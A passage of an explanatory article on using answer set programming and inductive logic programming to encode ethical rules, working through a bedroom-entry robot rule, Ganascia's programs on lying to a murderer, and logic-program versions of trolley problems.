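# Answer set programming and inductive logic programming for encoding ethical rules in machines

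## How answer set programming and inductive logic programming work

Answer set programming (ASP) and inductive logic programming (ILP) are kinds of logic programming, which means writing a program as a set of logical rules. In ASP, a person writes rules that describe a problem, and software called a solver finds every acceptable set of conclusions. In ILP, a form of machine learning, a person supplies examples and the system searches for rules that fit them. Researchers have used both in machine ethics since the mid-2000s. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes the field's aim as building machines that can compute and choose the best ethical action. A programmer who starts from a stated ethical theory can write it out in ASP, while a researcher who has only verdicts on particular cases can use ILP to try to recover the principle behind them.

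Ethical rules tend to have exceptions, which classical logic handles badly. Suppose a home robot may not enter a bedroom unless there is an emergency. This could be written as two statements, that the robot may not enter any bedroom and that it may enter any room with an emergency in it. If a bedroom catches fire, the statements contradict each other, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Writing the exception into the first statement ("if the room is a bedroom and there is no emergency, the robot may not enter") removes the contradiction, but the prohibition can then be derived only with proof that there is no emergency, which a robot in a quiet corridor does not have. Each further exception, such as an invitation from the sleeper, adds another condition that must be disproved.

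Classical logic is monotonic, which means that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. In non-monotonic reasoning, a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in *Answer Set Programming: A Primer*, trace ASP to research on non-monotonic logics, whose inventors wanted to model common sense and the beliefs of an agent with incomplete knowledge.

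### The bedroom rule as a program

Two lines of ASP are enough for the robot's rule.

```
bedroom(b1).
forbidden(R) :- bedroom(R), not emergency(R).
```

The first line is a fact, which states that b1 is a bedroom. The second is a rule. Its conclusion, or head, is to the left of `:-`, which means "if". Its conditions, or body, are to the right, separated by commas that mean "and". `bedroom`, `emergency` and `forbidden` are predicates, or named properties, and a predicate applied to a particular thing, such as `bedroom(b1)`, is an atom. The capital R is a variable that stands for any room. The word `not` expresses default negation, so `not emergency(R)` holds when the program provides no way to show `emergency(R)`. The rule therefore forbids the robot from entering R if R is a bedroom and the program gives no reason to believe there is an emergency there.

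A solver concludes `forbidden(b1)` from these two lines. If a smoke detector adds the fact `emergency(b1).`, the condition `not emergency(b1)` fails and the solver no longer concludes `forbidden(b1)`, even though the rule is unchanged.

ASP has a second negation. Strong negation, written with a minus sign, means that the program shows something to be false. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added it because earlier logic programs had no direct way to deal with incomplete information. With it the rule could read:

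```
forbidden(R) :- bedroom(R), -emergency(R).
```

If the program contains only `bedroom(b1)`, this version yields no prohibition, since nobody has reported that all is well in b1. The choice between the two signs settles what the robot does when its information runs out. With a broken smoke detector and the `not` version, the robot keeps out while someone inside may be choking. With the minus version, the same robot is under no prohibition and may walk in on a sleeper. Which of these is the better mistake is a moral question, and the programmer answers it by picking a symbol. (A programmer who wants to treat silence as denial can say so openly, with the rule `-emergency(R) :- bedroom(R), not emergency(R).`)

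### What counts as an answer set

An answer set is one self-consistent set of conclusions that a program supports. The exact test comes from Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, a paper of 1988. First replace the variables by constants in every possible way, so that only atoms about particular things remain. Then take any candidate set of atoms M and simplify the program in the light of it:

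1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some atom a in M.
2. In the rules that are left, strike out all the `not` conditions.

The result is the reduct. It contains no default negation, so there is exactly one smallest set of atoms that satisfies all its rules, called its minimal model. M is an answer set if and only if it equals the minimal model of this reduct. The test is meant to ensure that a rational agent could hold M as its set of beliefs given the program. If the agent assumes M, it must be able to derive every atom in M and no others.

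The two-line program is small enough to check by hand. Its only atoms are `bedroom(b1)`, `emergency(b1)` and `forbidden(b1)`, so there are eight candidate sets. Four of them lack `bedroom(b1)` and fail because that fact is in every reduct. The other four go as follows, with "(b1)" omitted.

| Candidate M | Reduct | Minimal model of the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {bedroom} | `bedroom.` `forbidden :- bedroom.` | {bedroom, forbidden} | no |
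| {bedroom, forbidden} | `bedroom.` `forbidden :- bedroom.` | {bedroom, forbidden} | yes |
| {bedroom, emergency} | `bedroom.` | {bedroom} | no |
| {bedroom, emergency, forbidden} | `bedroom.` | {bedroom} | no |

The candidate {bedroom, emergency} fails the reduct test because no rule supports the emergency. In classical logic, however, both lines of the program are true in this set, and no smaller subset makes both true. Classical logic therefore leaves open the possibility of an emergency in b1, so it doesn't follow that the robot must stay out. If someone adds `emergency(b1).` as a fact, the same set passes the test, because step 1 deletes the rule, the two facts remain, and their minimal model is {bedroom, emergency}.

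The current language standard, *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019), states the test slightly differently. It keeps only the rules whose whole body, including `not` conditions, is true in M, and requires M to be a minimal model of those rules. The difference doesn't affect programs like this one. Lifschitz, in *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model*, reviews a range of such definitions and reports that they agree on traditional Prolog-style programs. The only addition needed for strong negation is to treat `-emergency(b1)` as a separate atom and reject any set that contains both it and `emergency(b1)`.

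### Choices, constraints and costs

So far the program labels rooms and leaves open what the robot does. Two more rules give it a choice.

```
enter(R)    :- bedroom(R), not stay_out(R).
stay_out(R) :- bedroom(R), not enter(R).
```

Each action follows from the absence of the other, so the program now has two answer sets, one with `enter(b1)` and one with `stay_out(b1)`. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz considered their semantics inapplicable to programs with several such sets or none. ASP later came to treat each answer set as one solution to the problem, and a program without answer sets as describing a problem without a solution. Prolog, the older and better-known logic programming language, loops endlessly on a pair of rules like this one. It is also sensitive to order. Eiter and colleagues show a Prolog program for reversing lists in which swapping two conditions of one rule makes a query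 run forever. In ASP the order of rules and conditions does not affect the meaning.

One of the two answer sets is unwelcome. If there is no emergency it contains both `forbidden(b1)` and `enter(b1)`, because nothing yet connects the prohibition with the action. A constraint makes the connection. It is a rule without a head, and it rules out every answer set that satisfies its body:

```
:- enter(R), forbidden(R).
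```

Without an emergency, the only remaining answer set is now the one with `stay_out(b1)`. In an emergency, `forbidden(b1)` no longer holds and both actions remain possible. A programmer can write an obligation in the same form. For example, `:- emergency(R), stay_out(R).` would require the robot to go in during an emergency. Such constraints are absolute, so if the door is locked during an emergency and another constraint rules out entering locked rooms, the program has no answer set and gives the robot no guidance.

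An answer set may violate a weak constraint, but each violation adds a penalty. The solver returns the answer sets with the lowest total penalty.

```
:~ emergency(R), stay_out(R). [1@2, R]
:~ enter(R).                  [1@1, R]
```

The first line penalizes leaving an emergency unattended, and the second penalizes intruding into a bedroom. In `[1@2, R]`, the 1 is the weight, the 2 is the priority level, and the R makes the solver count each room separately (otherwise two neglected rooms would add no more penalty than one). The solver adds up the weights at each level. One answer set is better than another if it has the lower total at the highest level where they differ. In an emergency, entering has a penalty of 0 at level 2 and 1 at level 1, while staying out has a penalty of 1 at level 2 and 0 at level 1. The robot goes in because entering has the lower penalty at level 2. If the door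 is locked, the robot can only stay out, so the program still has an answer set, but one that includes the penalty for staying out.

Levels and weights represent different moral views. If neglect is on a higher level than intrusion, no number of intrusions can outweigh one neglected emergency, but four intrusions can if both concerns are on the same level, with a weight of 3 for neglect and 1 for intrusion.

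### What a solver does and what it costs

In the popular system clingo, a program called gringo first removes the variables, a step known as grounding, and a program called clasp then searches the variable-free result for answer sets (Semmelrock and Friedrich, *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem*, 2026). Solvers do not go through candidates one at a time as the table does.

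Grounding alone can take a lot of computation. A rule with v variables, in a program with d constants, can turn into as many as d^v ground rules. In the worst case, the size of the ground program is therefore exponential in the number of variables per rule (Beiser, Woltran and Hecher, 2025, *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics*). The bedroom rule has one variable and yields one ground rule per room. A rule about a person, a room and a moment in time has three variables, and with 100 constants it can yield a million ground rules. In practice gringo does better, because it builds only the instances whose conditions could be true. It also fully evaluates any part of a program in which no predicate depends on its own negation through a chain of rules. This is true of the original two lines, so grounding already gives their answer and clasp is left with nothing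 to solve.

The solver then searches by guessing and checking consequences, as *Efficiently Coupling the I-DLV Grounder with ASP Solvers* (2018) outlines. It picks an atom or its negation, assumes it, and derives everything that the rules force as a result. If the consequences contradict each other, the solver analyses the conflict, adds a constraint that blocks the same combination, undoes the choices that led there and makes another. It stops when it has an answer set or a proof that there is none. When there is no emergency, the robot example requires no guess. `forbidden(b1)` already holds, so the constraint forces `enter(b1)` to be false, and `stay_out(b1)` follows. In an emergency, the solver has to guess one of the two actions, compute its penalty, and then look for an option with a lower penalty.

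Because this amounts to an exhaustive search, clasp guarantees that it will find a solution if one exists and that any solution it reports as best is optimal. *Using Answer Set Programming for HPC Dependency Solving* (2022) emphasizes the importance of this property. The guarantee is attractive for ethics, where a missed option could be the only decent one, but the search can be slow. Deciding whether a ground program has an answer set is NP-complete, and every known method needs exponential time on some inputs.

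The size at which grounding becomes impractical depends on the problem. Semmelrock and Friedrich tested several ASP systems on a simplified industrial task, placing things in cabinets and cabinets in rooms, with one hour and 32 GB of memory per run. The standard approach of grounding first and solving afterwards handled up to 400 things. Alpha, a system that grounds rules only as the search needs them, handled about 2,100. Real configurations may have 30,000. One constraint in their program has four variables, two for things and two for cabinets, so with 400 things and 80 cabinets it has about 252 million ground instances. A moral dilemma with a handful of people and actions is far smaller, but a household robot that has to reason about many rooms, people and moments together could reach this scale fairly quickly.

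### Learning the rule from cases

In all of this a person wrote the bedroom rule. ILP tries to find it. In the standard form of the task, which Cropper and Dumančić set out in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (2020), the system receives background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E+ and a set of negative examples E−. It has to return a set of rules H, the hypothesis, such that

- B together with H entails every example in E+ (H is complete), and
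- B together with H entails no example in E− (H is consistent).

Say that the robot's owner has labelled four cases.

| Room | Bedroom | Occupied | Emergency | Owner's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | yes | yes | no | forbidden |
| b2 | yes | no | no | forbidden |
| b3 | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| k1 | no | yes | no | allowed |

The middle columns go into B as facts: `bedroom(b1)`, `occupied(b1)` and so on, and `room(...)` for all four rooms. E+ contains `forbidden(b1)` and `forbidden(b2)`, and E− contains `forbidden(b3)` and `forbidden(k1)`.

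There are infinitely many possible rules, so the user has to narrow them down. The most common way is to write mode declarations, which are templates that specify which predicates a learned rule may contain.

```
modeh(1, forbidden(+place)).
modeb(1, room(+place)).
modeb(1, bedroom(+place)).
modeb(1, occupied(+place)).
modeb(1, emergency(+place)).
```

`modeh` specifies what may appear in the head of a rule, and `modeb` what may appear in its body. The number, called the recall, limits how often the predicate may occur in one rule. `place` is the type of the argument, and the plus sign requires a variable that already appears in the rule. A minus sign would allow a new variable, and `#` a constant. If the system may also put `not` in front of a body predicate, each of the four body predicates is absent, present or negated, which makes 3^4 = 81 possible bodies. With ten predicates there would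 be 59,049.

A top-down learner starts with a rule that is too general and adds conditions. `forbidden(R) :- room(R).` covers all four cases, two of them wrongly. Replacing `room` by `bedroom` gets rid of the kitchen, but b3 is still in. Adding `not emergency(R)` removes b3 and keeps b1 and b2:

```
forbidden(R) :- bedroom(R), not emergency(R).
```

This is the rule from the start of the robot's program, and no shorter rule in the space fits the four cases. Default negation is necessary because room b3 has every property that b1 and b2 have, plus an emergency, so any rule without `not` that forbids entry to b1 or b2 also forbids entry to b3. Cropper and Dumančić give a similar textbook example, where the rule "a bird flies if it is not a penguin" is learned from three birds that fly and a penguin that does not.

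The result depends heavily on which cases the owner happened to label. Without the kitchen example, the rule `forbidden(R) :- room(R), not emergency(R).` fits just as well and is just as short, but a robot that adopted it would stay out of every room where there was no emergency.

Real labels contain mistakes, so most systems don't require a perfect fit and instead look for rules that cover as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. When B and H together have several answer sets, "entails" becomes ambiguous. Brave learning requires an example to hold in at least one answer set, while cautious learning requires it to hold in all of them. Many ILP systems avoid this ambiguity by learning only Prolog-style rules, but ILASP, described by Law, Russo and Broda (2020) in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, learns full answer set programs, including weak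 constraints.

### Why use these tools for ethics

Dyoub and colleagues begin their case for logic programming in ethics by arguing that ethical rules are default rules, which allow exceptions, and that a non-monotonic language can state them as they are. The bedroom program shows that such a rule can be written, but it doesn't define an emergency. A person or other software has to decide that a cry in the night counts as one before the rule can use it, and much of the moral difficulty may lie in that decision.

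They also expect the rules to be readable, so that a user can see why a machine acted as it did and an ethicist can correct it. Some experimental evidence from outside ethics supports this. In a study by Muggleton and others that Dyoub and colleagues cite, participants could not work out a relational concept from the data by themselves, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition that an ILP system had learned. Seven lines about a bedroom are readable, but a layperson might not see the moral commitment in the difference between `not` and a minus sign, or in `1@2`, and larger programs contain many such details.

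The remaining claim is that ILP needs few examples, which would matter a great deal here because expert verdicts on moral cases are scarce and expensive. Four cases were enough for the robot, but only because the background knowledge already contained the right predicates. Without `emergency`, b1 and b3 are indistinguishable, so no rule can forbid one and allow the other. Cropper and Dumančić note that ILP is often criticized for relying on hand-made background knowledge. This criticism is more serious in ethics, because whoever chooses the predicates decides in advance which features of a situation can count morally.

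## Whether to lie to a murderer: three ethical theories as programs

In 1796 the writer Benjamin Constant considered a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. He held that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that the murderer has no right to it. Immanuel Kant replied a year later that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions, even in this case. Philosophers still disagree, and Prokob (2019), in *Pourquoi être sincère?*, takes Kant's side.

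Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, moved the scene to occupied France, where the Gestapo asks for a friend hidden in the house, and wrote three ASP programs that decide what the host should answer. One follows Kant and one follows Constant. The third, which he called Aristotelian, compares the consequences of the possible actions. The rule for acting is almost the same in all three:

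```
act(P,G,A) :- person(P), goal(P,G), action(A),
              solve_goal(P,G,A), not unjust(A).
```

Person P, who has goal G, does action A if A achieves G and nothing shows that A is unjust. Here the goal is to answer the murderer's question, and both the truth and a lie achieve it. One constraint forbids two different actions for the same goal, and another requires the host to answer rather than stay silent. The Kantian program replaces `not unjust(A)` with `maxim_will(P,G,A)`, which means that A follows from a maxim (a personal rule of conduct) that P has adopted. Constant's program uses `principle(P,G,A)` instead.

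### The Aristotelian program

An action is unjust if its worst consequence is worse than that of another action, and just if the comparison goes the other way.

```
just(A)   :- worst_consequence(A,C), worst_consequence(B,D),
             worse(D,C), not unjust(A).
unjust(A) :- worst_consequence(A,C), worst_consequence(B,D),
             worse(C,D), not just(A).
```

The programmer has to supply the consequences and the ranking. The constant `i` stands for the host.

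```
consequence(A,A).
consequence(tell(i,truth), murder).
better(A,A).
worse(murder,A)      :- not better(murder,A).
worse(tell(P,lie),A) :- not better(tell(P,lie),A).
```

Every action is a consequence of itself, and if the host tells the truth, a murder also follows. The two `worse` rules make lying and murder each worse than anything else unless the program declares them better. The only such declaration is `better(A,A)`, which compares an action only with itself, so a lie is worse than a murder and a murder is worse than a lie.

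The worst consequence of telling the truth is the murder, and the worst consequence of lying is the lie itself. Each action therefore satisfies the comparison in both rules. As with entering the bedroom or staying out, the `not` conditions allow either action to be just or unjust. If both were just, the host would have to do both, which one constraint forbids. If both were unjust, the host would give no answer, which the other constraint forbids. The host tells the truth in half of the remaining answer sets and lies in the other half.

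To get a decision, Ganascia adds the fact `better(tell(P,lie), murder).` A lie is then no longer worse than a murder, telling the truth is unjust, and every answer set contains the lie. He concedes that no general principle supports this preference and that the programmer has to state it.

The rules also break down when the options are equally bad. If a lie would also lead to a murder under the new ranking, neither action is unjust, the acting rule derives both, and the constraint against doing both leaves no answer set. Ganascia later published a complete listing in a chapter of *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems*, edited by Trappl (2015). Its reworked rules treat such a tie as an open choice. Before he adds the preference, that version has exactly four answer sets, because a second person, Paul, faces the same choice as the host. Ganascia calls the approach consequentialist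 in that chapter, which fits better than the old label. Wright (2018) objects in *Rightful Machines* that Aristotle's ethics concerns what a person of good character would choose, and that the program contains nothing about character.

### The Kantian program

Kant wanted a test that presupposes no ranking of outcomes, so this program drops `worse` altogether. The host may adopt a maxim of telling the truth when questioned or a maxim of lying, but not both. These lines test the choice:

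```
maxim_will(P, question(P), tell(P,S)) :-
              maxim_will(i, question(i), tell(i,S)).
trust(P)    :- not untrust(P).
untrust(P)  :- maxim_will(P, G, tell(P,lie)).
:- not ideal_world.
ideal_world :- not trust(P).
```

The first rule gives the host's maxim to everybody, following Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims they could will as universal law. The program does not use Kant's separate rule against using people merely as means. The next two rules make a person trustworthy unless that person has a maxim of lying. Ganascia describes the last two as requiring that at least one person in an ideal society can be trusted. If the host lies, everybody lies, nobody is trustworthy, and the maxim fails. Ganascia reports the verdict that the host should tell the truth, even though the friend dies. Somebody else, such as Peter, may lie without violating the trust requirement,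 since the host can distrust Peter and still trust the others.

The `ideal_world` rule printed in the conference paper does the opposite, making the world ideal when at least one person is *not* trustworthy. If the host tells the truth and everybody follows, this condition fails and the constraint rejects the answer set. If the host lies and everybody follows, the answer set passes, so the printed program would return the lie.

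This is almost certainly a misprint, although the paper prints the line twice. It contradicts both the prose and the reported result, and Ganascia says he tested his programs with a solver. Larroque (2014), in *Simulation des raisonnements éthiques par logiques non-monotones*, a talk summarizing Ganascia's work, gives the rule as `possible_society :- trust(P).`, which does what the prose describes. The passages Wright quotes from Ganascia's 2007 journal article, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, have the same `trust` and `untrust` rules but no rule for an ideal world, so they don't settle the matter. The conference printing is careless elsewhere too, spelling one predicate both `maxim_will` and `maxim_of_will`, which a solver would treat as unrelated.

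The universalizing rule in Wright's quotations differs from the one above in that it gives other people the host's maxim only if they have no different maxim. Combined with the corrected trust rule, this would let the host lie as long as the program listed one committed truth-teller, because that person would remain trustworthy. Kant's test concerns what would happen if everybody adopted the maxim, so the habits of actual people should not affect the result.

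Powers suggested in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) that a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing their maxims for consistency, perhaps with the help of added "buttressing" rules. Ganascia's program illustrates why a consistency test alone is not enough. Universal lying produces a contradiction only because the programmer added a constraint on `ideal_world` that requires somebody to be trustworthy. Without it, a world in which everybody lies is a consistent answer set.

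Wright objects that this turns Kant into a consequentialist, for whom general distrust is an intolerable result. Ganascia invites the objection by describing a society with a right to lie as a nightmare. But the trust rule also has a more Kantian reading. In one of Kant's examples, somebody makes a false promise to repay a loan. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises, and making one would no longer get anyone a loan. Similarly, if everybody lied when questioned, the Gestapo would not believe the host, and the lie would protect nobody.

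A bigger problem is how the program describes the maxim. Its `tell` predicate has arguments for the speaker and for truth or lie, but none for the hearer, so the only maxim of lying it can express is to lie whenever anyone asks. It can't express "Lie to murderers who are looking for their victims." If everybody adopted that maxim, murderers could believe nobody, but the rest of society could still trust each other. Ganascia explains the omission by saying that speech is a public act for Kant and communication between two people for Constant. He may be right about Kant, but the program's verdict then depends largely on the missing hearer argument.

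### Constant's program

Constant's program adds the hearer, H.

```
principle(P, question(P,H), tell(P,H,truth)) :-
              not not_deserve(H, tell(P,H,truth)).
principle(P, question(P,H), tell(P,H,lie)) :-
              not_deserve(H, tell(P,H,truth)).
not_deserve(H, tell(P,H,truth)) :-
              worst_consequence(tell(P,H,truth), C),
              worse(C, tell(P,H,lie)).
```

The first rule is the general duty to tell the truth, which holds unless the program can derive that the hearer H does not deserve it. (`not_deserve` is the name of a predicate, and the `not` in front of it is default negation.) The second rule prescribes lying to an undeserving hearer. The third rule classifies a hearer as undeserving if the worst consequence of telling the truth is worse than a lie.

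Every answer set now contains the lie, and Ganascia points out that nobody had to state that a lie is better than a denunciation. The program still depends on a ranking, though, because its third rule requires murder to be worse than a lie. The old value rules supply this comparison. They also make a lie worse than murder, which caused the stalemate in the Aristotelian program, but Constant's third rule checks only the first comparison.

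This definition of desert ignores what the hearer has done or intends. Under it, an innocent neighbour whose gossip would reach the Gestapo does not deserve the truth, while a murderer who asks for the time does. Constant gives the definition some support, since he wrote in the sentence Kant attacks that "no one has a right to a truth that harms others". He gives less support to the second rule. If the murderer has no right to the truth, the host may lie, but it doesn't follow that the host must. Wright notes that Constant's principle might also permit telling the murderer the truth and that no answer set reflects this.

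### How much the theories decide

A single line is enough to settle or reverse the verdict of each program.

| Program | Verdict | Change | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian | either | add `better(tell(P,lie), murder).` | lie |
| Aristotelian | either | add `better(murder, tell(P,lie)).` | truth |
| Kantian, corrected | truth | put `not` back before `trust(P)` | lie |
| Constant's | lie | add `better(murder, tell(P,H,lie)).` | truth |

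Wright concludes that the Aristotelian and Kantian answer sets merely reflect the programmer's normative choices. This is right about the Aristotelian program, which gives no verdict until the programmer ranks lies against murders. In the Kantian program and Constant's, the theory also determines which facts can matter. The theories differ in this respect, and a programmer can easily check this by deleting the fact that telling the truth leads to a murder. The Aristotelian program and Constant's then both prescribe telling the truth, but the Kantian verdict stays the same because its rules about maxims and trust don't refer to consequences.

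Ganascia and three colleagues have since removed the ambiguity from `deserve`. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Pablo's Falangist interrogators want to know where his comrade Ramon is. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first tells them that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false, and then that he is in the cemetery, where Ramon happens to be. The Falangists kill Ramon. Kant argued that a liar is responsible for this kind of accident, because speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether what they say is true.

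The program has two versions of Constant's exception. One permits a lie to a hearer with murderous intent, and the other permits a lie if Pablo expects honesty to turn out worse. Both versions permit Pablo's two lies. Icard and colleagues then replace the Falangists with a good friend who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. Without the `murderer` fact, the first version forbids the lie, while the second still permits it, as Ganascia's 2007 rule would. The program encodes Kant's theory as a fixed prohibition on lying, without the universalizing test, alongside a prohibition on enabling a killing. If Pablo cannot stay silent or evade the question, the two prohibitions together forbid everything he could say.

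The second version of the exception relies on numbers that the programmer chose, −4 for a killing and −3 for a harm. Under the rules printed in the paper, Pablo expects −4 from honesty and −3 from naming the cemetery, since the Falangists would punish him when they found nobody there. The lie is permissible by one point, and rating the harm at −5 would reverse the verdict. The verdict also depends on how the exception is worded. *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, a talk on the same story by Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), used an exception that required both an undeserving hearer and a better outcome than honesty, and the cemetery lie was impermissible.

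### Generalism and particularism

Ganascia hoped that programs like these could overcome the old opposition between moral generalists, who base ethics on general principles, and moral particularists, who hold that it has to start from each particular situation. A default rule seems to offer something to both, because it prohibits lying in general but recommends a lie when the truth would violate other duties. Ganascia's *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents* describes the goal as a system of conflicting rules in which the most specific one applies.

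In Constant's program, Ganascia wrote the exception into the general rule by hand. The solver does not determine which rule is most specific, so if the rules were simply "tell the truth to anyone who asks" and "lie to the undeserving", both would apply to the murderer, and the constraint against doing two things at once would leave no answer set.

A particularist can object that a default rule is still a principle, and so are its exceptions. Two situations described by the same atoms get the same verdict, however much they differ in other ways. Nor does a feature have to count in the same direction everywhere. In a bluffing card game, deceiving the other players is no wrong at all, so there is nothing for an exception to override. A programmer could add this line to Constant's program:

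```
not_deserve(H, tell(P,H,truth)) :- bluffing_game(P,H).
```

This permits the bluff for a bad reason, since the other players have done nothing to forfeit their right to the truth. It also makes lying compulsory, so a player would have to bluff whenever somebody asked about the cards.

The best reply is that the new line did not change the duty of truth. Programmers can add exceptions as cases come up, so a principle doesn't need a complete list of them in advance. And a particularist who judges the card game and the interrogation differently should be able to name a difference between them, which the programmer can then encode with a better predicate than `not_deserve`.

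This reply works against Constant's objection to Kant that general principles are too rigid. It is weaker against the particularist, because none of Ganascia's rules helps anyone notice the morally relevant difference.

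## Trolley problems as logic programs

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and somebody can save them by an act that kills one other person. Small changes to the story alter what most people think is permissible. A program that only counted deaths would give the same verdict in every version, so the versions help test whether a program represents more than the number of deaths.

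In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, published in a journal in 2009, Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote logic programs for six versions of the trolley problem.

- **Bystander.** Hank can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man.
- **Footbridge.** Ian can shove a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The man's body will stop it, and he will die.
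- **Loop.** Ned can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track leading back to the five. A heavy man on the side track will slow it enough for them to escape, and it will kill him.

Pereira and Saptawijaya rely on a survey by the legal scholar John Mikhail, in which most people permitted Hank's act and rejected Ian's and Ned's. The doctrine of double effect fits this pattern. It can permit a harm that is a foreseen side effect of achieving a greater good, but it forbids harming someone as an intended means to that good. Hank's act would save the five even if the man on the side track stepped off it, whereas Ian's and Ned's acts can save them only if the trolley hits someone.

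Many philosophers nevertheless think that Ned may throw the switch. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect offers a justification by distinguishing acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. Ned turns the trolley to get it away from the five. The track loops back, so the trolley would threaten them again, but the man's presence on the loop prevents it from killing them. On Kamm's view, Ned acts because the trolley will hit the man, not in order to hit him. If the loop were empty and Ned pushed a man onto it, he would be acting in order to have the man hit, which both doctrines forbid.

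### Proposing acts and filtering them

Pereira and Saptawijaya's system, ACORDA, uses abduction to find the possible acts. Abduction normally means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Their *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* gives the example of a closed library, which could be explained by it being the weekend or by the librarians being on strike. The programmer lists the available hypotheses, called abducibles, and the system looks for a combination that makes the observation true without breaking a constraint. In ACORDA the abducibles are acts, and the system works out the consequences of each.

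These are the main rules for the footbridge case. The variable `Thing` stands for whatever Ian might shove, and `<-` means the same as `:-`.

```
expect(shove(Thing)) <- stand_near(Thing).
on_track(Thing)      <- consider(shove(Thing)).
stop_train(Thing)    <- on_track(Thing), heavy(Thing).
kill(1)              <- human(Thing), on_track(Thing).
kill(0)              <- inanimate_object(Thing), on_track(Thing).
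end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- inanimate_object(Thing), stop_train(Thing), kill(N).
end(save_men, i_kill(N))  <- human(Thing), stop_train(Thing), kill(N).
```

Ian can shove anything that stands near him. If it is heavy, it stops the trolley. The last two rules describe the outcome. `ni_kill(N)` means that N people die without anyone intentionally killing them, and `i_kill(N)` means that the killing is intentional. Other rules cover the option of watching, which leads to `end(die(5))`. A hard constraint then removes every option that includes an intentional killing (`falsum` stands for a contradiction):

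```
falsum <- intentional_killing.
intentional_killing <- end(save_men, i_kill(Y)).
```

Finally, a preference rule compares the remaining options and discards the one with more deaths:

```
elim([end(die(N))]) <- exists([end(save_men, ni_kill(K))]), N > K.
```

A companion rule discards the rescue if it would kill at least as many people as it saves. The system applies the constraint before it compares deaths, so it has already ruled out shoving the man. If it compared deaths first, shoving him would rank above watching, because it causes one death instead of five. When Pereira and Saptawijaya put a heavy rock on the footbridge next to the man, ACORDA kept two options, shoving the rock and watching, and selected the first.

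In the other three cases, throwing a switch sends the trolley towards a heavy object with a man standing in front of it ("man in front"), drops a heavy man into the trolley's path ("drop man"), or collapses a footbridge with a man on it, stopping the trolley ("collapse bridge").

| Case | Majority view of the fatal act | Options after the constraint | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | permissible | watch, throw switch | throw switch |
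| Footbridge | impermissible | watch | watch |
| Loop, double effect | impermissible | watch | watch |
| Loop, triple effect | impermissible | watch, throw switch | throw switch |
| Man in front | permissible | watch, throw switch | throw switch |
| Drop man | impermissible | watch | watch |
| Collapse bridge | permissible | watch, throw switch | throw switch |

Under double effect, the constraint's verdicts match the majority's in all six cases. Mikhail's survey asked whether Hank *may* throw the switch, but the preference rule leaves throwing it as the only option in ACORDA's final answer.

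The majorities are also weaker than the table suggests. Wright points out that 48% of Mikhail's respondents thought Ned's act permissible, so "impermissible" in the loop case stands for a nearly even split. The majority verdict that a program reproduces for the loop also depends on which case people read first. In an experiment by Liao and others that Wright cites, 56% rejected turning the trolley onto the loop after reading a case like the footbridge, but 68% accepted it after reading one like the bystander's.

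### Who decides that a killing is intentional

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object that the program is "told" whether the killing is intentional. The programmer writes `i_kill` into the rule for the footbridge and `ni_kill` into the rule for the bystander, and the constraint only checks the label. They argue that the conditions `human`, `stop_train` and `kill` do not indicate intention, so the programmer could as easily have given them the other label. They add that every new dilemma needs a new program, and that the rules state the link between an act and its outcome, whereas a moral reasoner would have to infer it.

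This is exactly right about the bystander program, which has a single rule for the outcome of throwing the switch:

```
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N).
```

It is a little unfair to the other five. Their double-effect versions use the same pair of rules with small changes. Together, these rules amount to a general principle that a killing is intentional if a human body stops the trolley. This is a crude version of "the victim is a means", but the program does apply it to the facts.

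However, the principle's verdict can change with how the programmer describes the scene. The facts in the man-in-front program place the rock on the side track but place the man, Jack, only "in front of" the rock, although he is on the side track too. If a programmer added that fact and made Jack heavy, the program would derive that his body slows the trolley, class his death as intentional and forbid throwing the switch, even though the rock would have slowed the trolley without him.

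For triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced the labels with `standing_hitting`, for a man already on the loop, and `placing_hitting`, for a man Ned pushes there, and made only the second an intentional killing. The classification therefore depends on whether saving the five takes a further act against the victim. It leaves out Ned's reason for throwing the switch, which is what Kamm's distinction is about. If Ned hated the man and threw the switch to have him hit, the program would still permit it. In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, a later summary, Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules of each case and on the doctrine.

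Berreby and colleagues describe the world without moral labels, and their program computes causes using the event calculus, a general formalism for reasoning about events. The program classifies diverting the trolley with the switch as permissible and pushing a person onto the track as impermissible.

### Would the five have lived without the death?

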